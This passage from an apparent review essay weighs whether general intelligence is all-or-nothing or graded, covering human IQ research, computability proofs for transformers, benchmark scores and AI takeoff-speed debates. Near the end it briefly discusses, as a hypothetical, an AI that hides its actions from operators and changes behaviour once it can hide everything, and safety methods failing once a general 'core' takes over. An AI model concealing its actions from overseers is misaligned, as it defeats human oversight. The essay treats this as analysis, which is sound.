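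A high heritability figure doesn't show how genes have their effect. Pinker suggests that genes may lead people to choose different environments, so that a child who finds reading easy spends more time in libraries. This would help explain why heritability rises as people get older and gain more control over their lives. Deutsch could accept all of that, since he told Patel that software can be genetic too, in the sense that it is there at the beginning, and that people can still change it.

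But Deutsch thinks the division into genes and environment leaves out creativity, the main influence on what people do. His example in Walker is Michael Chang, a tennis player much shorter than most of his rivals, who may have succeeded because he put more thought into making up for his height. Pinker points out that on many traits, identical twins who grow up together correlate at only about 0.5, so something besides their genes and their home must make them differ. He thinks it may be chance events in the brain's development, while Deutsch would rather explain it by what each twin decided. On IQ tests, however, such twins correlate at about 0.85, which leaves much less for their decisions to explain.

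### What schooling adds

Deutsch is right that learning changes IQ scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. People with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, so the researchers used three kinds of study that try to separate cause from effect:

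| Type of study | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law raised the school leaving age | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the date that decides when they start school | 5.2 |

In the last type of study, a child born on August 31 may have had a year more of school than one born on September 2. The figure from these studies is higher partly because they test children who are still in school, while many of the others test adults. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits even in old age.

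A better home can also raise IQ scores. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and his colleagues studied 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which the biological parents raised one boy and adoptive parents, who were usually better educated, raised another. The adopted brothers scored 4.4 points higher on average. Genes and upbringing can therefore both have large effects on the same scores.

It is less clear what schooling improves. Ritchie and his colleagues studied about 1,000 Scots who had taken tests at age 11 and again at about 70. The results fitted better with education improving particular skills than with it raising the general factor. We would expect this if schools give people knowledge and methods to use with a capacity they already have, but also if people differ in a capacity that schools can't change.

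### Arithmetic without number words

Some of the best evidence for Deutsch comes from people whose languages have few number words. The Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for numbers above five. In 2004 Pierre Pica and his colleagues showed them clouds of dots and found that they could compare and add large approximate quantities about as well as French speakers. But they made many more mistakes when they had to subtract exactly, such as taking four dots from six, and they did worse as the starting number grew.

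French people can keep track of exact quantities because they have learned to count, not because they have a special organ for subtraction. In 2022 Benjamin Pitt and his colleagues tested this more directly among the Tsimane', a people in Bolivia who vary widely in how far they can count. Most could match exact numbers of objects only up to about the highest number they could count to. These differences were within one culture, so they are hard to explain by a general unfamiliarity with tests.

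The Pirahã, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, are a harder case. Their language has no words for exact numbers, according to the linguist Daniel Everett, who lived with them for years. Everett reported that they asked him to teach them arithmetic because they worried that traders were cheating them. After eight months of evening classes, none had learned to count to ten. They wanted to learn and had a teacher, so Deutsch can't explain this by a lack of interest.

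He could still say that eight months wasn't long enough for adults who had grown up without any idea of exact number, and other evidence favors that answer. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found that Pirahã villagers could not reliably match more than three objects. Pirahã in another village had done better in an earlier experiment, and Everett and Madora suggested that this was because she had taught number words there.

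### People on autopilot

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) argues that people are not generally intelligent all the time, although both sides of this debate usually assume they are. Samples of text from GPT-2, a language model from that year, looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them. Only when she concentrated did she notice that a species named after its single "distinctive horn" had four horns in the next sentence, and that day turned to dusk just as the morning mist cleared. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

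Constantin concluded that people who aren't concentrating produce and judge language much as the model does, by which words usually go together. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who found that his average student learned which words go together but usually gave the wrong answer when an exam question required a deeper understanding. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple math problem.

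Constantin's evidence is mostly personal experience. Some of her readers said they could easily tell from a conversation how clever someone was, and she conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was more common than it is. Missing an absurdity also doesn't show that the reader's general intelligence had stopped working. Constantin noticed her own attention drift during a sample about video games, which she doesn't care about, so something in her mind was deciding what was worth the effort.

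But if she is even partly right, a single test may be a poor measure of what a person could do. This helps Deutsch, because interest could then affect performance on every kind of mental task. Two people with the same capacity could get very different results if one concentrated for an hour a day and the other for six. The binary view can accept this too, since people can have a capacity without using it.

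If people can explain things only while they concentrate, everyday behavior is weaker evidence that they are universal. Someone can drive home, chat about the weather and write a dull essay without using the ability that is supposed to set us apart. People's attention spans would also limit which explanations they reach, unless they can write down their progress and continue the next day.

### One capacity at different speeds?

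Small differences in how fast people learn can produce large differences in what they know. Suppose a subject has twenty lessons, and a student can follow each one only if she understood all those before it. A student with a 99% chance of understanding each lesson in the time allowed has about an 82% chance of finishing the course, while a student with a 95% chance per lesson has only about a 36% chance of finishing. The second student may seem unable to learn the subject when all she needs is more time on a few lessons.

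Schools have tried giving students that time through mastery learning, in which students don't move on until they have passed a test on the current unit. James Kulik and his colleagues combined 108 evaluations in 1990 and found that these programs raised exam results by about half a standard deviation, with larger gains for weaker students. This suggests that some apparent limits on what students can learn are due to a shortage of time, although the gaps between students don't disappear.

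Most findings about human differences are therefore compatible with one capacity that people use at different speeds. The findings on number words and schooling fit especially well, since they show that culture can give people abilities they would otherwise lack. The general factor and heritability fit too, if people differ from birth in speed, memory or ease of learning. According to *Episode 53*, Hall goes further and argues that universality makes us all equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn. That doesn't follow, because two universal computers can differ enormously in speed.

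The findings on heritability are much harder to reconcile with Deutsch's claim that, brain damage aside, our differences come from knowledge, culture and interest. He could say that genes work by shaping children's interests, but then he would have to explain why such different interests lead to similar results on so many kinds of test.

Intellectual disability raises a further difficulty. Deutsch accepts that some people have hardware too damaged for a full human mind, and for severe disability this looks right. In 2016 Abraham Reichenberg and his colleagues found that the siblings of people with severe intellectual disability had ordinary IQ scores on average, which suggests that a specific accident or mutation caused the disability. But the siblings of people with mild disability scored well below average. Most mild disability therefore seems to be the low end of the same range as everyone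 else, with many small causes. If some of these people can't learn certain things even with ample time and good teaching, it will be hard to say where on that range universality begins.

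## Are current AI systems partly general?

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting one piece after another. Engineers have the whole program of every such model, whereas nobody can write out the program that a brain runs. The model's program consists of fairly short code and billions of numbers, called weights, which get their values in training. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will be able to do, but the code is simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about what such a model can compute.

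### What a transformer computes in one pass

Almost all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, and a small network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model chooses the next token.

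Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at once, and the number of layers is the same for a long text as for a short one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore compares transformers to circuits of fixed depth. Suppose a model reads a long list of swaps between five cups and must immediately say where each cup ends up. It could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model has layers.

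A layer can do somewhat more than combine pairs, and nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. But if a standard conjecture about circuits is right, no transformer that answers immediately can solve this problem for lists of every length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) say the same of finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. They call such transformers "far from Turing-complete".

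### What step-by-step reasoning adds

A model can do better by writing out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes is added to its input, so all its layers run again with the earlier results available. In the cup problem, it could write down the new order after every swap.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal found the following, and the last row comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta:

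| Steps allowed | What some transformer can do |
|---|---|
| About log n | Hardly more than with no steps |
| About n | Simulate any finite automaton |
| About n² | Find out whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that have an efficient method |
| No limit | Simulate any Turing machine |

To simulate a Turing machine, the model keeps a record of what the machine has written and how its head has moved. Suppose the machine writes x and moves right, writes y and moves right, then writes z and moves left. The model adds up the moves to get the head's current position, one square to the right of where it began. It then searches the record for the last time the head was there, when the machine wrote y.

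### One model for inputs of every length

Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that most proofs of this kind let the amount of text the model can process at once, or the precision of its arithmetic, grow with the length of the input. These proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger models. A universal machine has to handle inputs of every length by itself, but a model that people use has a fixed window of text and fixed precision.

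Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, showed that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. One reason is that it eventually gives different positions in the text the same code. Perfect precision wouldn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens can change the final output by at most:

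C × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n

C is a constant that depends on the model. With three layers and C = 1, the limit is about 0.048 for a thousand tokens and 0.00019 for a million. Changing one digit in a long sum changes the correct answer, but the effect on the model's output shrinks toward zero as the sum gets longer. The model therefore can't keep scoring the right token above the wrong ones by any fixed margin.

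In real systems, software around the model determines what to keep when a text no longer fits in the context window. Cui and colleagues found that this software affects what the system can compute more than the transformer does. If the software replaces old text with a summary, as several coding assistants can, the system is a finite automaton, and can't check whether the same word appears on both sides of a marker when the word can be of any length. If the software instead adds each new token to the end of a stored text and deletes the token at the front, where the model reads, the system matches a Turing machine confined to the tape its input occupies. A memory that the model can freely read and write makes the system universal.

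Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already connected a Google model to a memory of this kind and used it to simulate a universal Turing machine without changing any weights. But other software controlled the memory, so it was unclear how much the model contributed to the system's universality. A system that includes software able to run any Python program would be universal even if its model were useless.

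In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had the model do more of the computation. They used a lag system, which looks at the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. It resembles the system used in the proof for Rule 110. They found a set of 2,027 rules that makes a lag system universal, and a single prompt that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply them all correctly. The software only had to store the string and move along it.

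### Universal before training

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the result with Meta's Llama 4. They then got the same result with models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't follow a prompt, so the researchers trained a codebook to translate each symbol into an input for the model and its outputs back into symbols. With a suitable codebook, random models above a certain size applied all the rules correctly.

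Rule 110 is universal even though it relies on a cleverly designed starting pattern, so a model's reliance on a cleverly designed codebook doesn't rule out universality. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't extend what it can compute.

Basing general intelligence on Turing-universality is awkward because an untrained network that produces gibberish and a trained one that can explain photosynthesis are both universal when they have a suitable memory.

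Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that when a language model fails at reasoning, the cause is the prompt, not a limit on what the model can compute. They are right about computability, but the office computer with its payroll program has no such limit either. As Cui and colleagues note, Turing-completeness doesn't establish that a model can learn a solution or use it reliably.

A few results do connect computing power to learning. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with a chain of thought can be Turing-complete and still generalize to longer inputs. Generalizing here means that an idealized learner would find the right rule from all the examples of some length. Real training is far from ideal, so the proof shows only that such learning is possible.

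### A tree of ready-made modules

Ruthenis's doubts about language models concern how they learn, not their computing power. In his 2023 post, he asks how a model can use a variable with a nonsense name like "vulpnftj", which it has almost certainly never seen. He suggests that training gave it an arithmetic module with empty slots for a variable's name and value. On this account, the model learns something new from the prompt, but only by filling in slots that already exist.

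Ruthenis thinks language models do everything this way. Above the module for arithmetic there may be one for solving equations, and above that one for mathematical reasoning in general, with similar hierarchies for physics or literary criticism. If you ask a model to discuss the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, it combines what it has stored about him with what it has stored about philosophy. A general intelligence could build new modules when it needed them, but Ruthenis thinks a language model can't, because its modules form only during training.

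He admits this is hard to test. A model that plays a new board game well might be mixing strategies from similar games. Inventing a new field of science would settle the question, but he thinks only an AI far more capable than people could do that on request, and by then the test would come too late.

He also concedes that a model that kept acquiring modules would reach full general intelligence in the limit, though he thinks this would be extremely inefficient. This implies that systems without his special algorithm can come closer and closer to what a generally intelligent system can do, so abilities would come in degrees even though the algorithm might be all or nothing.

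### His predictions and what happened

In *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions published in early 2025, Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps", and that no known method would lead to AGI. He thought reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, would help mainly where answers are easy to check. He described the abilities of language models as small neighborhoods around isolated points, which match the problems in their training data. He wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident.

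His predictions were most accurate for mathematics, where he expected rapid progress. He thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, by the end of 2025. They took longer, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, compared with a best score of about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

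His doubts about independent research also have some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and research is the kind of work in which nobody can check an answer automatically.

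His claim about isolated points has not held up well. By September 2026 the best models could work out the rules of games they had never seen. His forecast is weak because it discounted better test results before they arrived, so he could call this another meaningless jump. But he did make one exception in advance, writing that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

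### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles reward reasoning about new problems more than memory. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

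These are some of the scores that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified:

| Test | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 5%; o1-preview, 18% (both 2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, about 3% (2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (early 2026) | Claude Opus 5, 30% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra, 63% (September 2026) |

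The last score comes from the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and keeps track of what has happened. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every company's models, so it gives the fairest comparison. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. As with the proofs about computing power, we have to ask how general the whole system is, not just the model.

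The scores on ARC-AGI-3 also make progress look more sudden than it was, because the foundation divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the system needs, then squares the result. A system that needs ten times as many moves as a person on every level scores 1%. One that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs one and a quarter times as many scores 64%.

In 2023 a commenter on Ruthenis's post predicted that a good test would show that language models have a modest amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The commenter expected this ability to grow more or less continuously rather than jump from nothing to the human level. The prediction has held up fairly well on these tests, where scores rose within months but passed through many intermediate values.

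The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 solved about half of the puzzles in the first test and almost none in the second, although people could solve both. A system that had crossed a universality line shouldn't fail so badly on slightly harder puzzles of the same kind. But o3's success on the first test is hard to explain if it had no general ability, unless training on similar puzzles was enough. A defender of the binary view can still say that a later model crossed the line, or that none has, but must then accept that systems below the line can do much that once seemed to require crossing it.

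### Scores for general intelligence

Some researchers define AGI as a matter of degree. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, an "expert" one would match the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%. The paper rates Deep Blue as a virtuoso but narrow system, and ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

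Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues went further in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which gives each AI system a percentage score. The paper compares systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. In reasoning about new problems, the area closest to what the commenter had in mind, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories.

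The total depends heavily on giving the ten areas equal weight. A system that was perfect in nine areas but could never remember anything new would score 90%. If we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, it would score zero. The same system can look almost general or not general at all depending on the method, so we can't use the percentages to decide which view is right. They do show that models can improve in many areas and still lack an ability that people rely on every day.

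In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They say a system needs enough breadth and depth, but it doesn't have to be perfect, universal or similar to a human. No person is an expert in everything. They also argue that we should judge machines' intelligence by what they do, because that's how we judge other people's. In an experiment published in 2025, for instance, people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

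Their comparison with people is a useful corrective to tests that no individual could pass. But "enough" breadth is vague, so two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Deutsch would also reject the chat experiment, because he doesn't count better imitation as progress towards thinking.

### What would convince Deutsch?

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a better test, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put to Deutsch. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

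So some evidence would convince him, although he rejects testing an AGI against a specification. "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story," he says. In his view, thinking is mainly choosing what to care about, and someone else makes that choice for a program that only turns prompts into outputs.

Altman's test would be hard to apply, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true. People also invent reasons for what they have done, so an inaccurate account wouldn't prove that a model can't think. A record of the model's work would be better evidence, because it could show whether the model dropped some problems for others and whether its reasons affected what it did next.

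Deutsch's answer sets a very hard test. Most people will never solve a great problem in physics, yet he thinks they are universal explainers. A model could therefore fail the test and still be a universal explainer, and his view gives us no easier test.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for partial generality, because a proof can be new and a computer can check it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and other software scores the results. This looks a lot like conjecture and criticism, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

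In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), one manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Another claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

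Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and mathematicians outside the company have had little time to examine them. Even a proof that passes the check needs a human reader, because the formal statement may not mean what the title suggests, and the result may be trivial or already known.

If even a few of the important results are correct and new, the models have created knowledge that wasn't in their training data. Ruthenis could say that the models only combined techniques they already had, but mathematicians do most of their work that way too. He would need to show that the proofs contain no new technique, which would require someone to read them.

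Deutsch could compare the model to a chess program, because a given conjecture sets a fixed goal and Lean supplies fixed rules. This reply is stronger for problems that people picked than for any the model chose itself. It also creates a difficulty for him, because finding a proof often involves inventing a new concept. If a system can do that without being an explainer, much of what we call creativity in mathematics doesn't require a universal mind.

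### From memorizing to learning

The best evidence for a threshold comes from much smaller models. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Louis Kirsch and his colleagues studied whether a transformer could learn how to learn. They created a huge number of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits, each with its own way of scrambling the pictures and assigning labels. The model saw a series of labeled examples from one task and had to label the next picture.

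A model can succeed at this by memorizing all the training tasks or by learning to recognize which of them it is facing, but neither method works on a new task. It can also work out from the examples how pictures and labels go together, which works even on tasks it has never seen.

The models memorized when they were trained on few tasks. When they were large enough and trained on many tasks, they learned to learn, and could even handle kinds of pictures that weren't in their training. The change was abrupt. When the researchers repeated the training near the boundary from different random starting points, almost every model either memorized or generalized.

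This is close to what Ruthenis would expect, since a general method replaces several special ones. But these were small models, and the method was general for only one type of problem. A model that could learn to sort any set of scrambled pictures still couldn't play noughts and crosses. In Deutsch's terms, the model had become universal in a narrow domain, as numerals did for arithmetic.

Later work has found a similar boundary. In 2023 Allan Raventós and his colleagues trained transformers to predict numbers from linear relationships. Models trained on up to some tens of thousands of relationships behaved as if no others existed, while those trained on more could handle new ones almost as well as the best general method. In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and his colleagues reported that they could predict the behavior of such models by treating it as a weighted mixture of memorizing and generalizing,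 with weights that shift during training. If so, a model can partly memorize and partly generalize, even where the shift between the two is quick.

Neither experiment shows whether large language models go through one large transition or thousands of small ones. If each type of problem has its own boundary, and a growing model crosses them at different times, its overall generality would rise gradually even though each crossing was sharp.

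## Would crossing a universality line make capability jump?

If a universality line exists and an AI system one day crosses it, Ruthenis expects the system's abilities to rise sharply soon afterwards. This doesn't follow from universality alone. Rule 110, for example, is universal but does nothing useful until someone programs it. To predict a jump, we also need a reason to think that crossing the line would make a system improve much faster.

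### Progress without outside correction

Ruthenis gave such a reason in the discussion under his 2023 post. He thinks a system below the line can't adapt to a new environment by itself. Something outside it, such as an experimental result or a training signal, has to correct its rules of thumb. A universal system can invent a concept, use it to reach another, and so on. Once it works mainly by building on its own ideas, its progress sustains itself.

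Mathematics is an example of how this could work, because a person can build new concepts out of earlier ones without doing experiments. Someone who can only count might invent multiplication as a short way of adding the same number repeatedly. She might then notice that 7 objects can be arranged in equal rows only as one row of 7 or seven rows of 1, call such numbers prime, and ask whether there is a largest one.

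It is harder where mistakes can't be found by reasoning, because small risks of error build up along a chain of ideas, as they did for the student with twenty lessons. If each idea has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones are, a chain of 100 has less than a 1% chance of being right throughout. A mathematician can limit this by checking her proofs as she goes, but a chemist who never ran an experiment would have no comparable way to find her mistakes.

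Ruthenis replied that the data we already have may be enough to answer far more questions than we have answered. His example was protein folding, where AI programs predict the shapes of proteins better than any method people had worked out by hand. If other sciences are like this, a fast enough thinker could make discoveries much more quickly than people can do experiments.

The example supports part of his argument, because the data did contain patterns that people had missed. But AlphaFold, the best-known of these programs, learned to predict shapes from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. It relied heavily on outside correction, which a self-sustaining system would have to do without.

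### A jump in level or a change in slope

A commenter agreed with Ruthenis that universality is binary but didn't expect a jump in capability. They thought the traits behind universality, such as how complex and general a system's rules of thumb are, would grow fairly smoothly, and that a system would become universal when those traits passed some threshold. Similarly, a child who reaches the minimum height for a roller coaster is hardly taller than she was the day before. The commenter thought the language models of 2023 might already be universal, depending on the definition.

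The roller coaster does give the child something new to do, and the commenter accepted that building on one's own abstractions could start a new feedback loop. But many other feedback loops would already exist. For example, researchers use better AI to build still better AI. The commenter saw no reason why the new loop should be much more powerful than those.

By this point they had moved from discussing a sudden rise in capability to discussing a sudden rise in its growth rate. The invented figures below show the difference for a system that scores 100 on some scale and has been gaining 10 points a year.

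| | Just after crossing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Jump in level | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Change in slope | 100 | 150 | 200 |

A change in slope gives people some time to react, but here it leads to a higher score within two years. The commenter granted that a large enough change in slope would have much the same consequences as a jump.

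*Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true jump from a continuous rise so steep that it looks like a jump from a distance. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, but too steep to ski down safely. It reports a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson of fast progress that doesn't require a jump. He expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

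Another commenter suggested replacing the binary property with the sum of a series. This works like Yudkowsky and Soares's chain reaction, with ideas in place of neutrons. If each idea leads to r more on average, and r is less than 1, one idea from outside produces:

ideas in total = 1 / (1 − r)

This gives 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. There is no limit once r reaches 1, so this model has a sharp line, but output rises steeply well before r reaches it. Progress just beyond the line can also be slow. With r at 1.01, the number of new ideas per round takes about 70 rounds to double, which is about sixteen months if a round takes a week and just over a minute if it takes a second. We can know that a system has crossed the line without knowing how long its rounds take or how quickly r will go on rising.

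### A core that starts small

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis expects the change inside a system to come slightly before the change in what it can do. At first, the core of general intelligence might have little computing power, and the system might seldom use that core, direct it badly, or let older habits override it. He compares this delay to the thousands of years that people with modern brains spent hunting and gathering before they built civilizations.

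Ruthenis doubts that researchers could make good use of the time this seems to give them to practice on a weak AGI, because such a system would still do nearly everything with its older, specialized parts. The safety methods that worked best on it would deal with those parts and ignore the core, so they would fail once the core took over.

He also thinks there may be no delay. Language models already have a wide range of skills and a great deal of computing power. If a core formed inside one, it would have far more of both than it needed, and the system might go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. Researchers could look for the core during training and stop as soon as it appeared, but they would need much better tools for seeing what happens inside a model.

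The first commenter raised the good objection that the jump might end at or below the human level, since Ruthenis thinks nearly all people are generally intelligent, yet most people couldn't take over the world. Developers could then add computing power slowly and watch what happened. Ruthenis answered that they wouldn't know when to be careful, because a weak AGI would behave much like a very capable system without a core.

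They discussed testing for the core by training an AI only on what people knew up to some date and asking it to make later discoveries. Ruthenis said that if the discoveries came soon after that date, the AI might only be combining existing ideas. If it had to get from 1940's knowledge to 2020's, most people would fail too, so only a dangerously capable AI could pass. He thought there should be a suitable interval between these, but was skeptical that anyone could identify it.

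The delay makes his view hard to test. If a system's capability doesn't jump, the system may have no core, or it may have one that is still too weak to matter. Researchers could tell these cases apart by looking inside the system, but nobody has described what the core would look like.

### Buying generality early

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that the first system to cross any universality threshold will be weak. He thinks it is a mistake to picture early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks. Such an AI would become universal only once it had everything else a person has, so it would be formidable from the start.

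However, if universality is extremely useful, developers will accept a system that is slow, expensive or bad at many tasks to get it sooner. The first universal systems will therefore be much less impressive than people.

Suppose that the first universal system costs $1,000 per task and that the price halves every year. At first, companies use it only for valuable tasks that no cheaper program can do. As the price falls to about $31 after five years and $1 after ten, they use it for more of their work. The effects are therefore spread over a decade, even though the system crossed the line on a single day.

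This wouldn't work if universality depended on one missing idea that had no inferior version. Christiano thinks that's unlikely, because AI has rarely depended so heavily on a single insight. He also suspected that researchers in 2018 could already have built AIs that would eventually learn to do anything, but that nobody bothered because such AIs would have been far too slow.

Christiano calls his forecast a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with a more sudden one. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

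### Small steps with large effects

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a written exchange. Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first universal AI would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he didn't think this would make its effects grow slowly, because its developers could respond to their success by giving it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also have abilities that our ancestors lacked when they began to think deeply, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

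He also objected to the idea that a slightly worse system must have slightly smaller effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, and less than 10% of our effect on the world. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators might do nothing suspicious, because they could still catch it. One that could hide everything would no longer have that reason to hold back. Its behavior could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

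These examples show that smooth progress can have sudden effects, but not that AI will follow the same pattern. Yudkowsky presented his own scenarios as possibilities that Christiano hadn't ruled out. He also challenged the other side to describe an AI general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself rapidly.

Later language models are a partial answer to him, since they are useful in many kinds of work and got better at unfamiliar problems in stages. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's forecast hasn't come true either. Ordinary economic growth doesn't count against Yudkowsky, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep growth on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around them.

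### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is that relatively few genetic changes separate chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear power stations. He concludes that a small change in a mind's design can bring many abilities at once.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for skill with technology, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so they should find crude versions of a useful ability long before they find the full one.

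The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated this with a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra. She learns it much faster than a beginner would because she already knows so much mathematics. Her ability in algebra jumps, while her ability in physics rises steadily. If she had set out to learn algebra from the start, there would have been no jump.

In 2020, Ngo examined Christiano's reply and asked why chimpanzees have so little culture. He thought evolution might not have selected for culture because language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for speech would gain little. He gave a 45% chance that this kind of explanation was the most important, 40% that it was culture not being very useful until an animal is good enough at other things, and 15% that it was culture needing complicated changes in the brain.

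The second possibility would count against Christiano's argument. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will reach ten people on average, counting its inventor, before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it will reach twenty people, and at 99% a hundred. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable, even if someone has been selecting for culture all along. A reader replied that some skills are easier to pass on than others. People might be able to teach fishing long before they could teach house-building, so the number of skills in a culture could still grow gradually.

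Ngo also doubted that developers would search as steadily as Christiano assumes. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If computing power grows while researchers overlook an idea, they may gain much more when they try it. Developers also shape a network's skills only indirectly, by choosing what to reward in training, and they may reward whatever is easiest to measure. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

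Shah answered that developers don't have to search perfectly and only have to select their systems for usefulness, which evolution never did. This is a good answer to the point about neglected ideas, but not to the one about copying. If culture becomes valuable all at once, developers who want it will still reach a steep part of the curve, only sooner.

### The long wait after thinking began

Deutsch thinks our ancestors could already create explanations when they were making clothes and campfires, before anatomically modern humans existed. Yet hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed, and he says that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. If he is right about when this ability began, our ancestors crossed the universality line long before their capabilities rose much.

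Deutsch blames their cultures. Traditions survive when people copy them faithfully, so the ones that lasted discouraged anything new. Children needed creativity to learn their elders' language and customs, but they grew up psychologically unable to depart from them. He thinks evolution favored creativity because it helped people preserve what their group already knew. A talent for innovation brought little advantage, because progress was too slow to make a difference within a lifetime.

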